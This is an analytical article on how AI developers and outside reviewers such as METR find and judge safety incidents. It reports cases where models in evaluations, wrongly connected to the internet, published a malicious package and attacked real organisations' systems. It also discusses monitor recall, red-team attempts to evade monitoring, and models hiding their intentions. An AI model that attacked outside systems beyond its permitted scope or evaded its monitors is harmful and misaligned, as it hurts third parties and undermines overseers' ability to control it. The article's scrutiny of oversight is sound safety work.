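In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic didn't find out until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this incident and three others that Anthropic had disclosed on July 30.

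In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. An internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released products because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards. Anthropic says the models were only trying to complete their exercises, and that it notified everyone affected.

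Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million, and its first stage marked 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for a second automated review. Anthropic used its own models and tools for examining the models' internal activity to work out what had happened, and confirmed four incidents.

The first search could have missed the January incident because it didn't include the relevant transcript, or because it did but failed to detect the harm. A larger search fixes only the first problem. Staff couldn't have read all 9.2 million transcripts themselves, because at ten minutes each that would take about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 770 people.

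The larger search may also have missed incidents. Anthropic already knew about three of them, so checking whether the new method found those three again could serve as a small test. But even if it found all three, its recall could be as low as 37% at the usual confidence level. Anthropic may also have designed the search with those cases in mind, which would make them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

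The January record was a log entry rather than a flag, because nobody was required to read it. In April, while the incident was still undiscovered, Anthropic said in its risk report that logging most evaluations made later investigations possible. That was true, and it gives the logged evaluations an advantage over the contractor chats, which Anthropic failed to record. A company can also search old records again when it has a better monitor. But the record did not help the affected organisations during the seven months before somebody read it.

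Timely review might also have prevented some of the later harm. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. If a reviewer had noticed in January that one of them was connected to the internet, Anthropic could have checked the other three before running newer models in them. A calculation that counts only the harm from the first incident omits this benefit.

A much simpler check could also have helped. The evaluations depended on having no internet connection, and software can test for one before each run and monitor for one during it. A reviewer who reads only the transcript sees the same false statement about a simulation that the model saw, and may accept the attack as part of the exercise. Network traffic records would show that it was not. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and plans more monitoring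 and more secure test environments.

### What METR found

Companies also cite their monitoring as evidence that they can safely keep developing more capable models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as the measures in its risk report held. Outsiders can't check that argument without access to the evidence behind it.

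METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had such access for an earlier report. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour. METR read the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

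One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 would find it very difficult to take ambitious harmful actions under monitoring and security, because its ability to hide its reasoning and carry out complex plans was limited. METR agreed but found significant problems in the supporting analysis, which left real uncertainty without changing the overall conclusion. More generally, it said Anthropic had shown little about the upper limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence for those limits was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and the tests of the model's ability to hide its intentions weren't demanding enough.

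This criticism matters for monitoring because a monitor's recall on clumsy misbehaviour may not apply to a more capable model. Research on trusted monitoring also tests monitors against models that are trying to avoid detection, which is harder than catching accidents.

Anthropic answered some of METR's objections in private, and METR withdrew or softened several as a result. For example, an automated check for whether training tasks might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic review of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the others. Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of whether the model could complete a hidden task unnoticed. The test had probably overstated the model's ability, which slightly reassured METR about the model but also made it expect slightly more mistakes in Anthropic's other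 experiments. Readers of the public report did not see these answers, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of them.

A METR staff member later spent three weeks testing the monitoring system for Anthropic's April report. The tester found several new weaknesses, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic fixed some of them. The newer monitor handled about 7.5 of the tester's ten types of attempt, up from five with the older version, but it caught almost no attempts of the most effective type.

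Anthropic replied in its report that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't discover and exploit the known weaknesses by itself, so the weaknesses should act more like a modest drop in the monitors' recall than a reliable way to evade them. It acknowledged that this defence depends partly on keeping the weaknesses secret. It also said the mistakes it had found in its training, monitoring and security didn't pose significant risks with this model, but the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable ones.

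METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own reports on OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools. It says it will investigate any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and disclose failures publicly where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides.

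Outside reviewers can still judge only the incidents that someone has found. METR said in March that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during testing, before the public release. METR's statement was still correct, because it was about public use. But a lack of known incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone has checked the records for them.
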